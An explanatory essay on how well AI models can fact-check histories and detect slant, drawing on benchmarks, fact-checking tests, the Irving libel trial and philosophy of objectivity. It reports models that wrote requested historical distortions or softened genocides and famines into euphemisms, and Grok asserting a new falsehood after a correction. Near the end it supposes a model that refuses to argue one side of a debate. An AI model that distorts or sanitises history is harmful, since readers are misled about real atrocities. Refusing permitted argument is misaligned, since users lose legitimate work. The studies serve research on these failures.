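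Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that he wrote his own version of the procedure and got the published seeds. For example, if you start the generator with the time 14:45:34 on 18 May 1997, the 139th number it produces is the seed of the curve P-192. This could hardly be a coincidence. A seed has 160 binary digits, so there are more than 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. Trying the first 10,000 numbers from each of the about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998 gives fewer than a trillion candidates. The chance that any of them would match a particular unrelated seed is less than one in 10³⁶, and the method reproduces all five seeds in the bounty.

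The result also weakens the suspicion about the NSA. Even if the agency had been free to choose its starting time, it would have had only about a billion options, too few for the one technique cryptographers had proposed for steering the choice towards a weak curve. A smaller puzzle is that the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the agencies published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for the missing half.

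Anyone with a computer can repeat the calculation, so readers can accept this correction without trusting Claude. Historians can seldom check their evidence this way. No program can recalculate how many people died in a famine, so an AI that corrects such a figure has to compare imperfect records and decide which to believe.

### Tests of historical knowledge

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a marking scheme, give a broader picture of what models know about the past. HiST-LLM, an early benchmark from 2024, showed that performance varied substantially between regions and periods, according to *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 study used the 2023 to 2025 history exams from the *Matura*, Poland's national school-leaving exam, to test GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4 and 4.20.

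Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest with 96.6%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 96.2%. Human candidates averaged 44.1%. Some of the questions and official answers may have been in the models' training data, since both are online. On one question, six of the eight models inferred the order of historical sources from what the sources described, but the question required considering who wrote them and in what circumstances. On others, a model named the right people or ideas but put them in the wrong period. Both mistakes would be serious in an AI that checks history books, because that work routinely involves dating a source and working out what its writer could have known.

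The essay marking also barely penalized models for arguing the wrong side. When a topic called for a counter-argument, models often agreed with the thesis anyway, and GPT-5.4 did so in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong way averaged 14.68 points out of 15, against 14.69 for those that argued the right way. A near-perfect essay score therefore reflects fluent writing more than sound historical argument.

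Models scored far lower on ProHist-Bench, a set of 400 questions that historians wrote about the examinations imperial China used to select officials for over 1,300 years. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, tested 18 models on it. These are the scores of some of them on the three main tasks, which were explaining terms, answering factual questions and historical reasoning:

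| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (thinking) | 26.7 |
| Kimi K2 (thinking) | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 14.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.7 |

The historians wrote about 27 marking criteria for each question, and a model earned points for each one it met. A short, accurate answer could therefore score badly, and a score of 28 doesn't mean that 72% of the model's statements were false. The prompt also affected the results, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 doubled its score to 26 with a different one. An AI model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the answers. Its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with those of historians, and a version of the same model came second. The newest models tested date from late 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do a year later.

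Gao and colleagues compared AI models' answers with those of about 20 history professors and doctoral students, some of whom had access to books. The best models were competitive on historical reasoning, but the historians with books did far better at explaining terms and answering factual questions. So when an AI corrects a specialist work, access to the specialist literature may matter as much as skill in reasoning. Giving the models a search system did not reliably help, because the collections it searched contained little good material on ancient history. All the models were also weak at reconciling conflicting records, which is a necessary part of checking facts when sources disagree.

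An exam also supplies the questions. In *Modern Times*, nobody had marked the doubtful sentences, so Claude had to decide which of thousands of claims to question. The historian Dan Cohen got only one answer right in the history section of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI. A quarter of the section's questions concerned naval battles. He then argued in *Asking Good Questions Is Harder Than Giving Great Answers* (2025) that good historical research, too, begins with new questions. Tests that score answers don't measure the ability to ask them.

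### Political claims and breaking news

Political claims are harder to score, because the correct answers depend on someone's judgment. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the ratings of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation that rates statements on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek to rate more than 6,000 of these statements. The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1.

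The researchers scored the models using *macro F1*, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*). For each rating they calculated 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if *P* and *R* are both high, then averaged the results, counting every rating equally. A perfect score is 1. Models that relied on their own knowledge scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Step-by-step reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search raised scores moderately. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

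*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, quotes the researchers' conclusion that models are limited by "whether they have access to the right information in the first place". But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do very well by finding the right summary and copying the rating. The experiment therefore can't show how much the evidence itself helped. The 0.90 score measures agreement with PolitiFact, so a model that corrected a PolitiFact error would have been marked wrong. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the low scores without summaries may no longer hold.

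Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested AI systems on claims that nobody had yet published a verdict on. From February 2026 its reporters put neutral questions about claims circulating online to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok, just before publishing their own articles. In five months Full Fact counted 39 major errors. For example, three of the five systems accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window as real, and Grok and ChatGPT mistook a video of a fire in Glasgow for one in Tel Aviv. The charity doesn't report how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

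The companies also dispute how representative the test was. Full Fact reached the models through a channel for software developers. OpenAI objected that most people don't use ChatGPT this way, and that some questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

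After Full Fact published its articles, the reporters asked the models again. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture now gave the right answer, and in other cases Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's work. But two Gemini models still identified a fake image of the Earth from space as real. Grok retracted a quotation it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then produced the false claim that he was not the mayor. The successful corrections often depended on a person having already checked the claim. An AI checking a history book can likewise draw on human work about famous events, but it has much less to draw on for a minor claim that no specialist has examined.

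## Can AI detect slant and omission when the individual facts are right?

A checker that goes through a history claim by claim can pass every sentence without detecting that they all favour one side. To find slant, it has to compare many claims and see which side they favour. Historians did this by hand for an English libel trial in 2000, and their work is a useful standard for an AI.

### Errors that run one way

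David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin Books. She had written that he distorted evidence to clear Hitler of blame. The defendants had to prove that Irving had misrepresented the record and had done so deliberately.

In *David Irving, Hitler and Holocaust Denial*, his expert report for the defence, Richard Evans examined whether Irving manipulated documents when he argued that Hitler did not know about the extermination of the Jews. Evans did not try to prove that Hitler knew. Irving had often cited a "chain of documents" that he thought showed Hitler protecting Jews. Evans and two research assistants compared Irving's translation of each document with the German and read it alongside other records of the same events. They also sampled other topics, such as Irving's account of the bombing of Dresden. The work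 took more than a year. Evans needed over seventy pages to check Irving's eleven-page account of Kristallnacht, the anti-Jewish pogrom of November 1938.

Irving described Hitler expelling a Nazi who had raided a Jewish shop, but did not mention that his source, a policeman, was a loyal Nazi testifying in Hitler's defence. He called the armed robbery of a Jewish printing house a "requisition". Goebbels wrote in his diary that Hitler wanted the police withdrawn during Kristallnacht, and Irving translated this as "hold back". He also claimed that Jews committed 31,000 frauds in 1930, mainly insurance swindles, although the official statistics showed at most 74 Jews convicted of insurance fraud. Checking numbers would catch only the last of these faults, but all four make the Nazis look better or their victims look worse.

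The judge, Charles Gray, accepted most of the criticisms. He wrote in his judgment, which the website Holocaust Denial on Trial reproduces, that he had seen no instance where Irving misstated the facts to Hitler's disadvantage. He argued that genuine mistakes would not be so consistent.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a careless author's errors are equally likely to help or harm the person he is writing about. The chance that all twenty errors would help is one in 2²⁰, about one in a million. A biased author could easily produce this pattern, so finding it is strong evidence of bias. If eleven errors helped and nine harmed, carelessness would be enough to explain them. Scattered errors can still matter. An essay from the American Historical Association describes a check of some scholarly essays that found mostly trivial slips, such as wrong page numbers and misspelled names, but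 these turned out to be warnings of more fundamental faults.

The arithmetic assumes the errors are independent. If an author copied five of them from one unreliable book, they count for little more than one. The arithmetic also assumes the auditor looked equally hard for errors in both directions. Lipstadt's side chose which episodes to examine, and many came from the documents Irving used to defend Hitler, where any errors were likely to be in Hitler's favour. Evans's samples from other topics reduce this problem but don't remove it. An AI could reduce it further by checking a whole book and listing every error it finds before anyone sorts them by direction.

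Even a real one-way pattern of errors does not prove intent, because an honest author who double-checks only unwelcome figures will produce one too. Gray therefore also relied on other evidence. Irving accepted a memorandum of uncertain origin that suited his case but dismissed an inconvenient letter about the ovens at Auschwitz as a forgery. He said the policeman's testimony was too long to include, though it ran to only five pages. Gray also considered Irving's political speeches and his links with neo-Nazis. An AI that has only the book could look for double standards in how the author treats sources, but it could not cross-examine the author.

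Irving replied that he had criticised Hitler in print and had made his documents public, which a dishonest historian would hardly do. Evans thought Irving was counting on readers to lack the time or expertise to check. Historians seldom trace one another's footnotes, partly because it takes so long. AI could make this much faster, at least for scanned documents.

### Testing the claim about Johnson's death tolls

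In its audit of *Modern Times*, Claude similarly claimed that Johnson takes the high estimate when the Left was responsible for the victims, as in Cambodia, the Cultural Revolution, the Gulag and the Soviet war dead. It claimed that he takes the low estimate when the Right was responsible, citing Sétif and Philippeville (both in French Algeria), Chile, the repression in Spain and Franco's referendum of 1947.

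The list needs checking. It includes a referendum, which has no death toll. German forces killed most of the Soviet war dead, so assigning those deaths to the Left means blaming Stalin for the scale of the losses. Claude also picked its examples after reading a long book full of casualty figures, so it may have left out figures that didn't fit. Krakowski pointed out that testing the claim would require comparing Johnson's numbers with the published estimates and checking those estimates for bias.

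One way to make the comparison is to calculate where each figure falls in the range of published estimates:

*p* = (*x* − low) / (high − low)

Here *x* is the book's figure, and low and high are the lowest and highest published estimates. A *p* of 0 means the author chose the lowest estimate and 1 means the highest. A value outside that range means that no published estimate supports the figure, which may be a factual error. The numbers in this example are invented:

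| Event | Side responsible | Low | High | Book's figure | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 100,000 | 300,000 | 280,000 | 0.9 |
| B | Left | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,700,000 | 0.7 |
| C | Left | 20,000 | 60,000 | 52,000 | 0.8 |
| D | Right | 1,000 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| E | Right | 10,000 | 50,000 | 22,000 | 0.3 |
| F | Right | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0.2 |

The average is 0.8 for the Left and 0.2 for the Right, a gap of 0.6. This gap suggests slant, but it is based on only six figures. One of the 20 ways to divide six events into two groups of three gives this result, so it would come up by chance 5% of the time. A proper test would use every death toll in the book.

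The choice of published estimates can reintroduce slant. Suppose an exile group once claimed that event A killed 900,000 people. If the checker includes that estimate, *p* for event A falls from 0.9 to about 0.23, although the book hasn't changed. If the checker also rejects the 11,000 estimate for event D as partisan, and the next highest is 3,000, *p* for event D rises from 0.1 to 0.5. These two decisions shrink the gap from 0.6 to about 0.24, and a checker with the opposite sympathies could just as easily widen it. An AI that collects the estimates itself makes many such decisions, and readers may never see them.

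Someone who hasn't seen the book's figures should decide which estimates to include and which side was responsible for each event, and should publish the list. The estimates should all cover the same deaths, since a Gulag toll that includes executions is not comparable with one that leaves them out. They should also date from before the book. Irving asked at his trial to be judged by the evidence available when he wrote, and Johnson should be judged the same way.

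Even then, *p* measures where a figure falls in the range, and the truth may be near one end. If the best evidence supports high tolls for the first group and low ones for the second, an accurate author will show the same gap as a biased one. A checker therefore has to assess the quality of the estimates before calling the pattern slant.

### Softening and omission

Ortu and colleagues studied how often language models themselves distort the past. Their dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, covers 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, they wrote a factual account that follows mainstream scholarship and one that follows a documented distortion. They asked five models about every event in 11 ways, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a fact-check, a commemorative speech and a social media post.

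Three AI judges (GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-235B and Gemma-3-27B) read each answer alongside both accounts and decided whether it was closer to the factual one. The majority decided. In a second round of requests, the researchers explicitly asked for the distorted version, for example by telling the model to defend a country against "false accusations". These are the percentages of answers that the judges did not place closer to the factual account:

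| Model | Neutral request | Distortion requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

The second column mainly shows that the models followed instructions. A model that writes the official Soviet line on Kyshtym when asked may still identify it as false. But the result matters if a government or company uses such a model to write history, because the model would usually comply.

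The judges also graded the answers that had failed under neutral requests. Only 0.8% to 4.2% of these, depending on the model, endorsed the distortion outright. More often the model softened the worst facts or left them out. Ortu and colleagues give the examples of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" and a state-made famine "agricultural difficulties". Softening and omission accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures and 44.3% of Mistral-7B's. Grok-3-mini leaned more towards false balance, treating the factual and distorted accounts as equally valid.

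Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most failures of any type of text, and fact-checks, structured data records and textbook chapters produced the fewest. It may be unfair to count some of these as failures, because a 280-character post has to leave things out and someone who asks for debate arguments usually wants both sides.

Rates also varied by country, from under 5% in much of Western Europe to over 35% for Iran, Estonia, Guinea and Croatia. But Iran's figure depends on a single event, and seven countries supply 84% of the dataset. The researchers suggest that models do better on well-documented events with broad international agreement, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's purges.

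The part of this study most relevant to detecting slant is its use of AI judges. To test the judges, five people independently assessed 30 of the answers. The researchers measured agreement with AC1, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The people scored 0.56 with one another, while the judges' majority verdict scored 0.72 against the people's majority verdict. This suggests that AI judges can do this particular task about as well as people. It doesn't show that they are better than a person, because the 0.72 compares majority votes, which cancel out some individual mistakes, while the 0.56 compares individuals.

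However, the task was easier than finding slant in a real book because the judges had both accounts, so they knew which facts a distorted answer would leave out. A checker reading an unfamiliar history has to work out what is missing, and comparing the book with others won't help if they all leave out the same thing.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Under neutral requests, GPT-4.1-mini's failure rate was 8% according to Qwen and 28% according to Gemma, but all three judges ranked Grok-3-mini best and Mistral-7B worst. When the researchers asked for distortion, Gemma gave GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the highest failure rates of the five models, while the other two judges gave them the lowest. Anyone who used just one of these judges to rank models could therefore get the order backwards.

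No professional historians helped write the accounts, and the sources were mostly English-language or Western. The models were medium-sized and dated from 2025 or earlier, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Better models would not remove the problem of choosing the two accounts. Ortu and colleagues acknowledge that what they treated as the core of an event affects every score for that event.

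### Fallacies and emotional wording

An account can also mislead through its reasoning. Researchers usually test whether AI can detect this by giving it short arguments that people have labelled as specific fallacies, such as "hasty generalisation" or "false dilemma". The results can only be as good as the labels, which people often disagree about.

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) gives an idea of how much people disagree about fallacies. It used 200 arguments and 800 versions that AI models had rewritten with emotional framing. Human annotators identified the fallacy, choosing from five types or "none", and made other judgements, such as which emotion the text expressed. At least two annotators gave the same answer in 73% of cases for emotion and 80.5% for how convincing the argument was, with fallacies somewhere in between. So in between 19.5% and 27% of cases, no two annotators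 agreed on the fallacy. If three people chose at random from the six fallacy options, at least two would match 44% of the time. The study also found that emotional framing made people worse at spotting fallacies, so loaded language can hide bad reasoning as well as slant an account.

An AI can match the majority answer of human annotators more often than the annotators agree with one another, though people often treat human agreement as a ceiling on its score. Suppose three annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree 68% of the time, and their majority answer will be right about 90% of the time. A perfect AI would therefore score about 90% against the majority, and an AI that scored 100% would be copying the annotators' mistakes. If the annotators share a political blind spot, their mistakes are not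 independent, and a high score could simply mean that the AI has the same blind spot.

*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) raises another problem with the labels, arguing that these tests reward models for recognising the form of an argument, whether or not the argument is bad. In the dispute over Kyshtym, the argument from silence was weak because of Soviet censorship, but it would be fairly good reasoning about an explosion near a town with several independent newspapers. A model can flag every argument from silence by its form, but to tell the good ones from the bad it also needs information about whether the press was free. In history, detecting a fallacy usually depends on background facts like this.

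One argument can also contain several faults, so *ForEx* (2026) allows each statement more than one label from a list of 13 fallacies. To find labels that the human annotators missed, it takes a group of AI models, removes those that differ most from the rest, and adds any label that at least half of the remaining models assign. This could fill real gaps in the human labels. But if most of the models made the same mistake about what counts as a fallacy, a model that didn't make it might be removed before the vote.

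AI may be better than people at judging an argument without being influenced by who made it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels saying whether a human or an AI had written a comment swayed people's judgements of its logic more than they swayed language models'. The result may not hold for party labels. People also rated hasty generalisations and false dilemmas as more logical than slippery-slope arguments and appeals to the majority. Hasty generalisation is an easy mistake to make in a history of a whole century, so human readers may be too lenient with such histories.

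### The same textbook, different stories

Slant can also come from how someone sets up an AI, even when the sources stay the same. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, put five questions from a Polish school textbook to four AI systems. Two were ChatGPT, one with its default settings and the other instructed to act as an analytical researcher. The other two were Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies, and an AI agent, both given the same textbook.

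On Brexit, NotebookLM's answer included the argument that leaving the EU was the only way to rebuild the "national soul". The agent wrote that Leave was more convincing for someone who cared most about control and identity. ChatGPT in its researcher role pointed out that this was an argument about values, which economic evidence alone could not defeat. Default ChatGPT gave a plain list of points for each side. These answers could give readers different impressions of the Leave campaign without containing a false statement. The study's twenty answers are too few to show how often each system would frame things this way.

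NotebookLM also misdated Stalin's move away from the New Economic Policy, which had allowed some private trade, giving 1792 instead of 1927 even though it had a textbook to consult. The surrounding explanation still made sense. Werner concludes that an answer can seem well grounded in its sources even when a crucial date is wrong. A checker that looks only at framing and argument could miss such an error, so it needs to check dates as well.

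The other three systems described the results of Stalin's central planning in different terms. The agent mentioned industrialisation along with "coercion and social costs". ChatGPT as a researcher wrote of modernisation "paid for with administrative violence", and default ChatGPT wrote of rapid industrialisation but "enormous suffering". A checker could reasonably flag "social costs" as a euphemism for mass death, or "enormous suffering" as emotive language in a school answer. Which phrase is flagged depends on the checker's standard for how plainly a textbook should condemn Stalin.

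## Who can say what counts as bias?

A checker needs a standard to label "social costs" a euphemism, and that standard might itself be biased. Testing whether the standard can tell fair accounts from biased ones is circular, because we need a standard to know which accounts are fair.

Philosophers call this the *problem of the criterion*. Roderick Chisholm put it as two questions: what do we know, and how do we decide whether we know it? Answering either one seems to require answering the other first. In *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), Chisholm was tempted to say that nobody has begun to philosophise until they have faced this problem and seen how unappealing every solution is.

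People and AI face the same problem in judging bias, because the standards they learn might themselves be biased. Suppose a developer trains an AI to detect slant, using passages that historians have labelled fair or slanted. As with PolitiFact's ratings, a high score would show only that the AI agrees with the people who supplied the labels. The developer could ask a second panel to check the first, or another AI to check both, but each new checker might also be biased. A human editor learned what a fair history looks like from teachers and books, which might have been slanted too.

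The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* lists three responses. A *sceptic* gives up on answering either question. A *methodist* starts with a method, such as trusting official records, and accepts whatever results it produces. A *particularist* starts with cases that seem clear and looks for a method that gets them right.

Chisholm was a particularist, and his approach works fairly well for bias. Irving's false statistics about fraud are a clear case of distortion, so any standard by which they are acceptable is a bad one. Trusting official records is also a bad standard, because it would have meant accepting the Soviet denials about Kyshtym. Chisholm admitted that particularism begs the question against the sceptic, who doesn't grant that any case is clear. A more practical weakness is that people have to agree on which cases are clear. They often agree about figures,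 but an admirer of Stalin and a survivor of the Gulag would choose different examples of a fair textbook.

### Detachment and point of view

Thomas Nagel, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), treats objectivity as a matter of degree. One view is more objective than another if it depends less on the viewer's own character and position. People become more objective by stepping back from their first view, asking how much of it comes from themselves, and forming a new view that takes this into account. An engineer who had worked at Mayak, for example, might notice that loyalty made him doubt Medvedev, and reread the evidence with that in mind. He could do this without a perfect standard of fairness, because he would only need to recognise one distortion.

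Detachment can also remove things that matter. The Norwegian bulletin on Kyshtym was extremely detached, and it left out what the villagers went through. Nagel accepts this point, arguing that some parts of reality, including conscious experience, can be understood only from a particular point of view, so the most detached account isn't always the best one. But his theory then has no rule for when a historian should stop seeking more detachment.

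Donna Haraway is more suspicious of detachment. In *Situated Knowledges* (1988) she calls the claim to see everything from nowhere a "god trick". She argues that everyone sees from a particular position, that people who claim otherwise are usually hiding theirs, and that observers become more objective by stating their position and taking responsibility for what they miss. A language model can easily seem to see from nowhere, because it writes impersonally and without a byline, even though particular people chose its data and training.

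Sandra Harding argues that honest researchers can still share a bias, because the usual checks in science, such as having someone else repeat the work, don't catch an assumption that all the researchers hold. Two language models can likewise miss the same errors in a book. Harding's *strong objectivity* requires researchers to study their own assumptions as critically as their subject, and to begin their questions from the lives of people whom the profession has excluded. A historian of the American South might start with what enslaved people wanted to know about the law instead of what senators said about it.

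The philosopher Louise Antony identified a problem for views like these, which she called the bias paradox. If nobody can be impartial, it seems unfair to criticise anyone for being partial. Harding's proposal also requires someone to decide which people count as excluded, and that decision needs a standard. Haraway replies that treating all positions as equally good is another way of pretending to have no perspective, and she doesn't think oppressed people are automatically right. Harding can reply that starting from the lives of excluded people raises new questions, and that the answers still have to fit the evidence. These replies work, but they rely on evidence to choose between perspectives.

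### Historians on their own objectivity

In *Metahistory* (1973), Hayden White argued that historians give events the shape of a story, such as a tragedy or a comedy, and that the events don't determine which shape. He called historical narratives "verbal fictions, the contents of which are as much invented as found".

The American Civil War of 1861 to 1865, in which eleven slave states tried to leave the United States, shows what he meant. In *Causes of the Civil War*, the historian Michael Woods explains how the choice of starting date changes the story. An account that begins with the Constitutional Convention of 1787 can make the war look like the unavoidable result of the founders' compromises. One that begins with the annexation of Texas in 1845 is about westward expansion, and one that begins with Abraham Lincoln's election in 1860 is about whether states may leave. All three could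 be free of factual errors, and an AI writing a history of the war would also have to choose a starting date.

In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker objects that if White were right, historians would be as divided as novelists. Yet historians with very different politics agree about a great deal. Tucker also thinks White confuses the finished text with the research behind it, because a history, unlike a novel, has footnotes that lead to evidence. White softened his position in a 1992 essay, accepting that the facts would rule out a comic or pastoral story of Nazi Germany if someone offered it as a literal account. So evidence can rule out some stories, though several may still fit it.

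In *That Noble Dream*, Peter Novick criticizes the ideal of the historian as a neutral judge of facts that exist before anyone interprets them. He traces how American historians adopted this ideal and how it fell into crisis. In his introduction, he compares pinning the idea down to "nailing jelly to the wall". For example, around 1900, white historians from the North and South reached a shared account of the Civil War and its aftermath, which they considered objective. Novick argues that they could agree largely because they shared a low opinion of Black Americans.

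This example is damaging, but it shows that those historians failed to be objective, not that objectivity is a bad goal. Novick could expose their racism only by reading the sources more fairly than they had. Thomas Haskell, who thought Novick's practice was better than his theory, made much the same point in *Objectivity Is Not Neutrality*, an essay that Books and Culture describes as a lengthy assessment of Novick's book.

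Haskell separates objectivity from neutrality, which Novick had treated as the same thing. Neutrality means taking no side, but a historian who takes a side can still be objective if they can set aside their wishes, understand a rival's argument from the rival's point of view, and answer it in its strongest form. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog notes that Haskell saw this as a kind of asceticism, and that it is hardest with beliefs the historian finds repellent. A historian who detests slavery can therefore write objectively about slaveholders and still condemn them.

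People are poor judges of their own detachment, and someone can describe a rival's view perfectly and then reject it for bad reasons. Rivals can partly remedy the first problem by saying whether they recognise their own argument. Developers could test an AI this way by asking it for the best case for an unpopular view and showing the result to people who hold that view. A good result would show that the AI describes the view fairly, but its final verdict could still be wrong.

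### Revision by evidence and revision by values

Tucker distinguishes three reasons for revising a history. New evidence can make an old claim improbable. Later events can change what seems significant, as when modern terrorism renewed historians' interest in the anarchist bombers of the early twentieth century. Historians can also change the values by which they judge the past. Only new evidence makes the older account less likely to be true, so an AI that proposes a revision should identify which reason applies.

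Historians can't avoid values, but Tucker thinks they can rank them. *Cognitive* values, such as precision and diligence in seeking evidence, help people reach the truth. *Therapeutic* values favour whatever makes an audience feel better, for instance by relieving guilt or flattering a nation. Tucker admires Tomáš Masaryk, a leader of the Czech national movement who helped expose supposedly ancient Czech poems as forgeries even though they suited his cause. He thinks the German historian Ernst Nolte tried to lighten German guilt by presenting Nazism as partly a response to Soviet communism. Tucker calls Nolte's history "morally deviant" but distinguishes it from Holocaust denial, because Nolte accepted the evidence that deniers reject.

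Tucker treats agreement within a large, varied and uncoerced group of historians as a sign, visible to outsiders, that they have put cognitive values first. An example with invented numbers shows why variety matters. Five historians each have an 80% chance of accepting a claim if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If their mistakes are independent, all five will accept a true claim about 33% of the time and a false one about 0.24% of the time, so unanimous acceptance is about 135 times likelier if the claim is true. If all five follow the same teacher, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one opinion, and the ratio falls to about 2.7.

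Novick's white historians are the obvious counterexample. They came from both sides of the war, which must have looked like plenty of variety. Tucker could answer that the group lacked the variety that mattered, because it paid little attention to Black scholars. That is true, but it is easier to say now than in 1900. People who use Tucker's test have to decide which differences between historians matter, so the test doesn't fully escape the problem of the criterion. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Our Knowledge of the Past* also points out that historians don't calculate probabilities as his theory describes, so the reasoning must be tacit.

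### Four baselines and one war

Anyone measuring an AI's bias has to choose a baseline for what counts as neutral, whether or not philosophers have agreed on one. Four baselines are common, and they lead to different answers about what caused the Civil War. The main alternative to slavery as an explanation for the war is *states' rights*, the idea that the Southern states were defending their authority against the federal government.

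| Baseline | What an unbiased account does | Result for the cause of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of public opinion | Takes the view of the typical member of the public | Close to states' rights in 2011, slavery in 2026 |
| Expert consensus | Follows most specialists | Slavery |
| Proportion to the evidence | Gives each explanation the weight its evidence supports | Mainly slavery, with an added trigger for the last four states |
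| Equal treatment of mirrored questions | Treats a question the same way when the sides swap places | An equal hearing for both, perhaps without a verdict |

An AI that followed the middle of public opinion would have changed its answer about the cause of the American Civil War between 2011 and 2026, although nothing about the war had changed. In Pew Research Center's *Civil War at 150* (2011), 48% of Americans said the war was mainly about states' rights, 38% said slavery and 9% volunteered that it was both. If "both" is placed between the other two answers, the median falls almost exactly on the border between "both" and states' rights. Another pollster, YouGov, found slavery ahead of states' rights by 41% to 33% in *Nearly half of Americans think North shares responsibility for Civil War* (2015) and by 63% to 20% in *Historical Figures and the Civil War* (2026).

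Some of the shift may come from the questions. CNN's *Civil War still divides Americans* (2011) reported a poll from the same month as Pew's in which 52% said that Confederate leaders seceded to keep slavery legal, and 42% said slavery was not the main reason. Pew's poll asked about the war instead of secession and got the opposite result. In Pew's poll, 60% of people under 30 chose states' rights, but by 2026, when that generation was in its thirties and early forties, only 12% of YouGov's respondents aged 30 to 44 chose it. Either many of them changed their minds or the polls measured different things.

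The baseline also depends on which public is asked. In 2026, 74% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans chose slavery as their answer. A baseline built from the whole country would match the view of the typical member of each party on this question, but it might not on another.

*What Twenty-First-Century Historians Have Said about the Causes of Disunion* (Woods, 2012) describes a "broad consensus" by the start of this century that slavery was central to the war's causes. The historian Edward Ayers noticed how far this was from Pew's result, and wrote in *Nearly half of Americans identify states’ rights as the primary cause* that virtually all American textbooks had emphasised slavery for decades. In 2011, then, an AI that agreed with historians would have looked biased to a researcher who used public opinion as the baseline, and vice versa.

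The consensus is narrower than it may seem. The Reconstruction Era's *Slavery as Cause of the Civil War* quotes the historian James Oakes as saying that most historians agree on why the slave states seceded but still argue about why Northern Republicans chose war over letting them go. *Rethinking the Origins of the Civil War* goes further and denies that historians agree on why the country went to war. Expert opinion also changes. The New Republic's *Why America's Battle Lines Matter* recalls the "blundering generation" theory, popular in the mid-twentieth century, which denied that a fundamental disagreement over slavery had caused the conflict. An AI that followed the leading historians of 1940 could have wrongly "corrected" what today's textbooks say about the war's cause.

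**Proportion to the evidence.** Four of the eleven seceding states published declarations explaining why they were leaving, which are unusually direct evidence of their reasons. Pierce sorts the contents by subject in *The Reasons for Secession*. Mississippi's delegates declared, "Our position is thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". All four states defended slavery strongly. They also argued that the Union was a compact that a state could leave once others broke it, but their main example of a breach was the refusal of Northern states to return people who had escaped from slavery. South Carolina even objected to another state using its rights, complaining that New York's courts would not let slaveholders bring slaves through the state.

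Georgia also objected to federal spending that helped Northern business, including spending on lighthouses, and Texas wanted better protection on its frontier. An account proportionate to this evidence would give most of its space to slavery, explain the compact argument, and mention these other grievances briefly.

The Abbeville Blog (2018) raises two objections. Only four of the first seven states to secede issued such declarations, and Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee and Arkansas seceded only after Lincoln called for 75,000 troops. Both facts are correct, but the states without declarations left other evidence of their reasons. Alabama's governor, for instance, justified sending envoys to other slave states by their "common interest in the institution of slavery" (American Historical Association, 2017). The compromises that Congress debated that winter also dealt with slavery, which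 suggests that the politicians thought the quarrel was about slavery.

The argument about the last four states is stronger. Virginia and Arkansas had rejected secession before the fighting began, so the call for troops is part of why they left. Slavery still mattered, because without it there would have been no rebellion for the troops to suppress. The American Historical Association treats why states seceded, what caused the war, and why soldiers fought as separate questions. An AI that treats them as one question will weigh the evidence badly, even if it is designed to be fair.

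This baseline also has a weakness, because somebody must weigh the evidence. Counting words in the declarations assumes that politicians gave their real reasons in public. That is a judgement, though it seems reasonable here, since the delegates had little to gain by inventing a motive that would later embarrass their defenders.

A researcher could ask an AI to argue that slavery caused the American Civil War, then ask it to argue that states' rights did, and compare the answers. If the AI writes a careful essay for one side and refuses to argue the other, it has treated the two sides unequally. AllSides' *Did Slavery Cause the Civil War?* similarly begins by sorting opinion into two camps.

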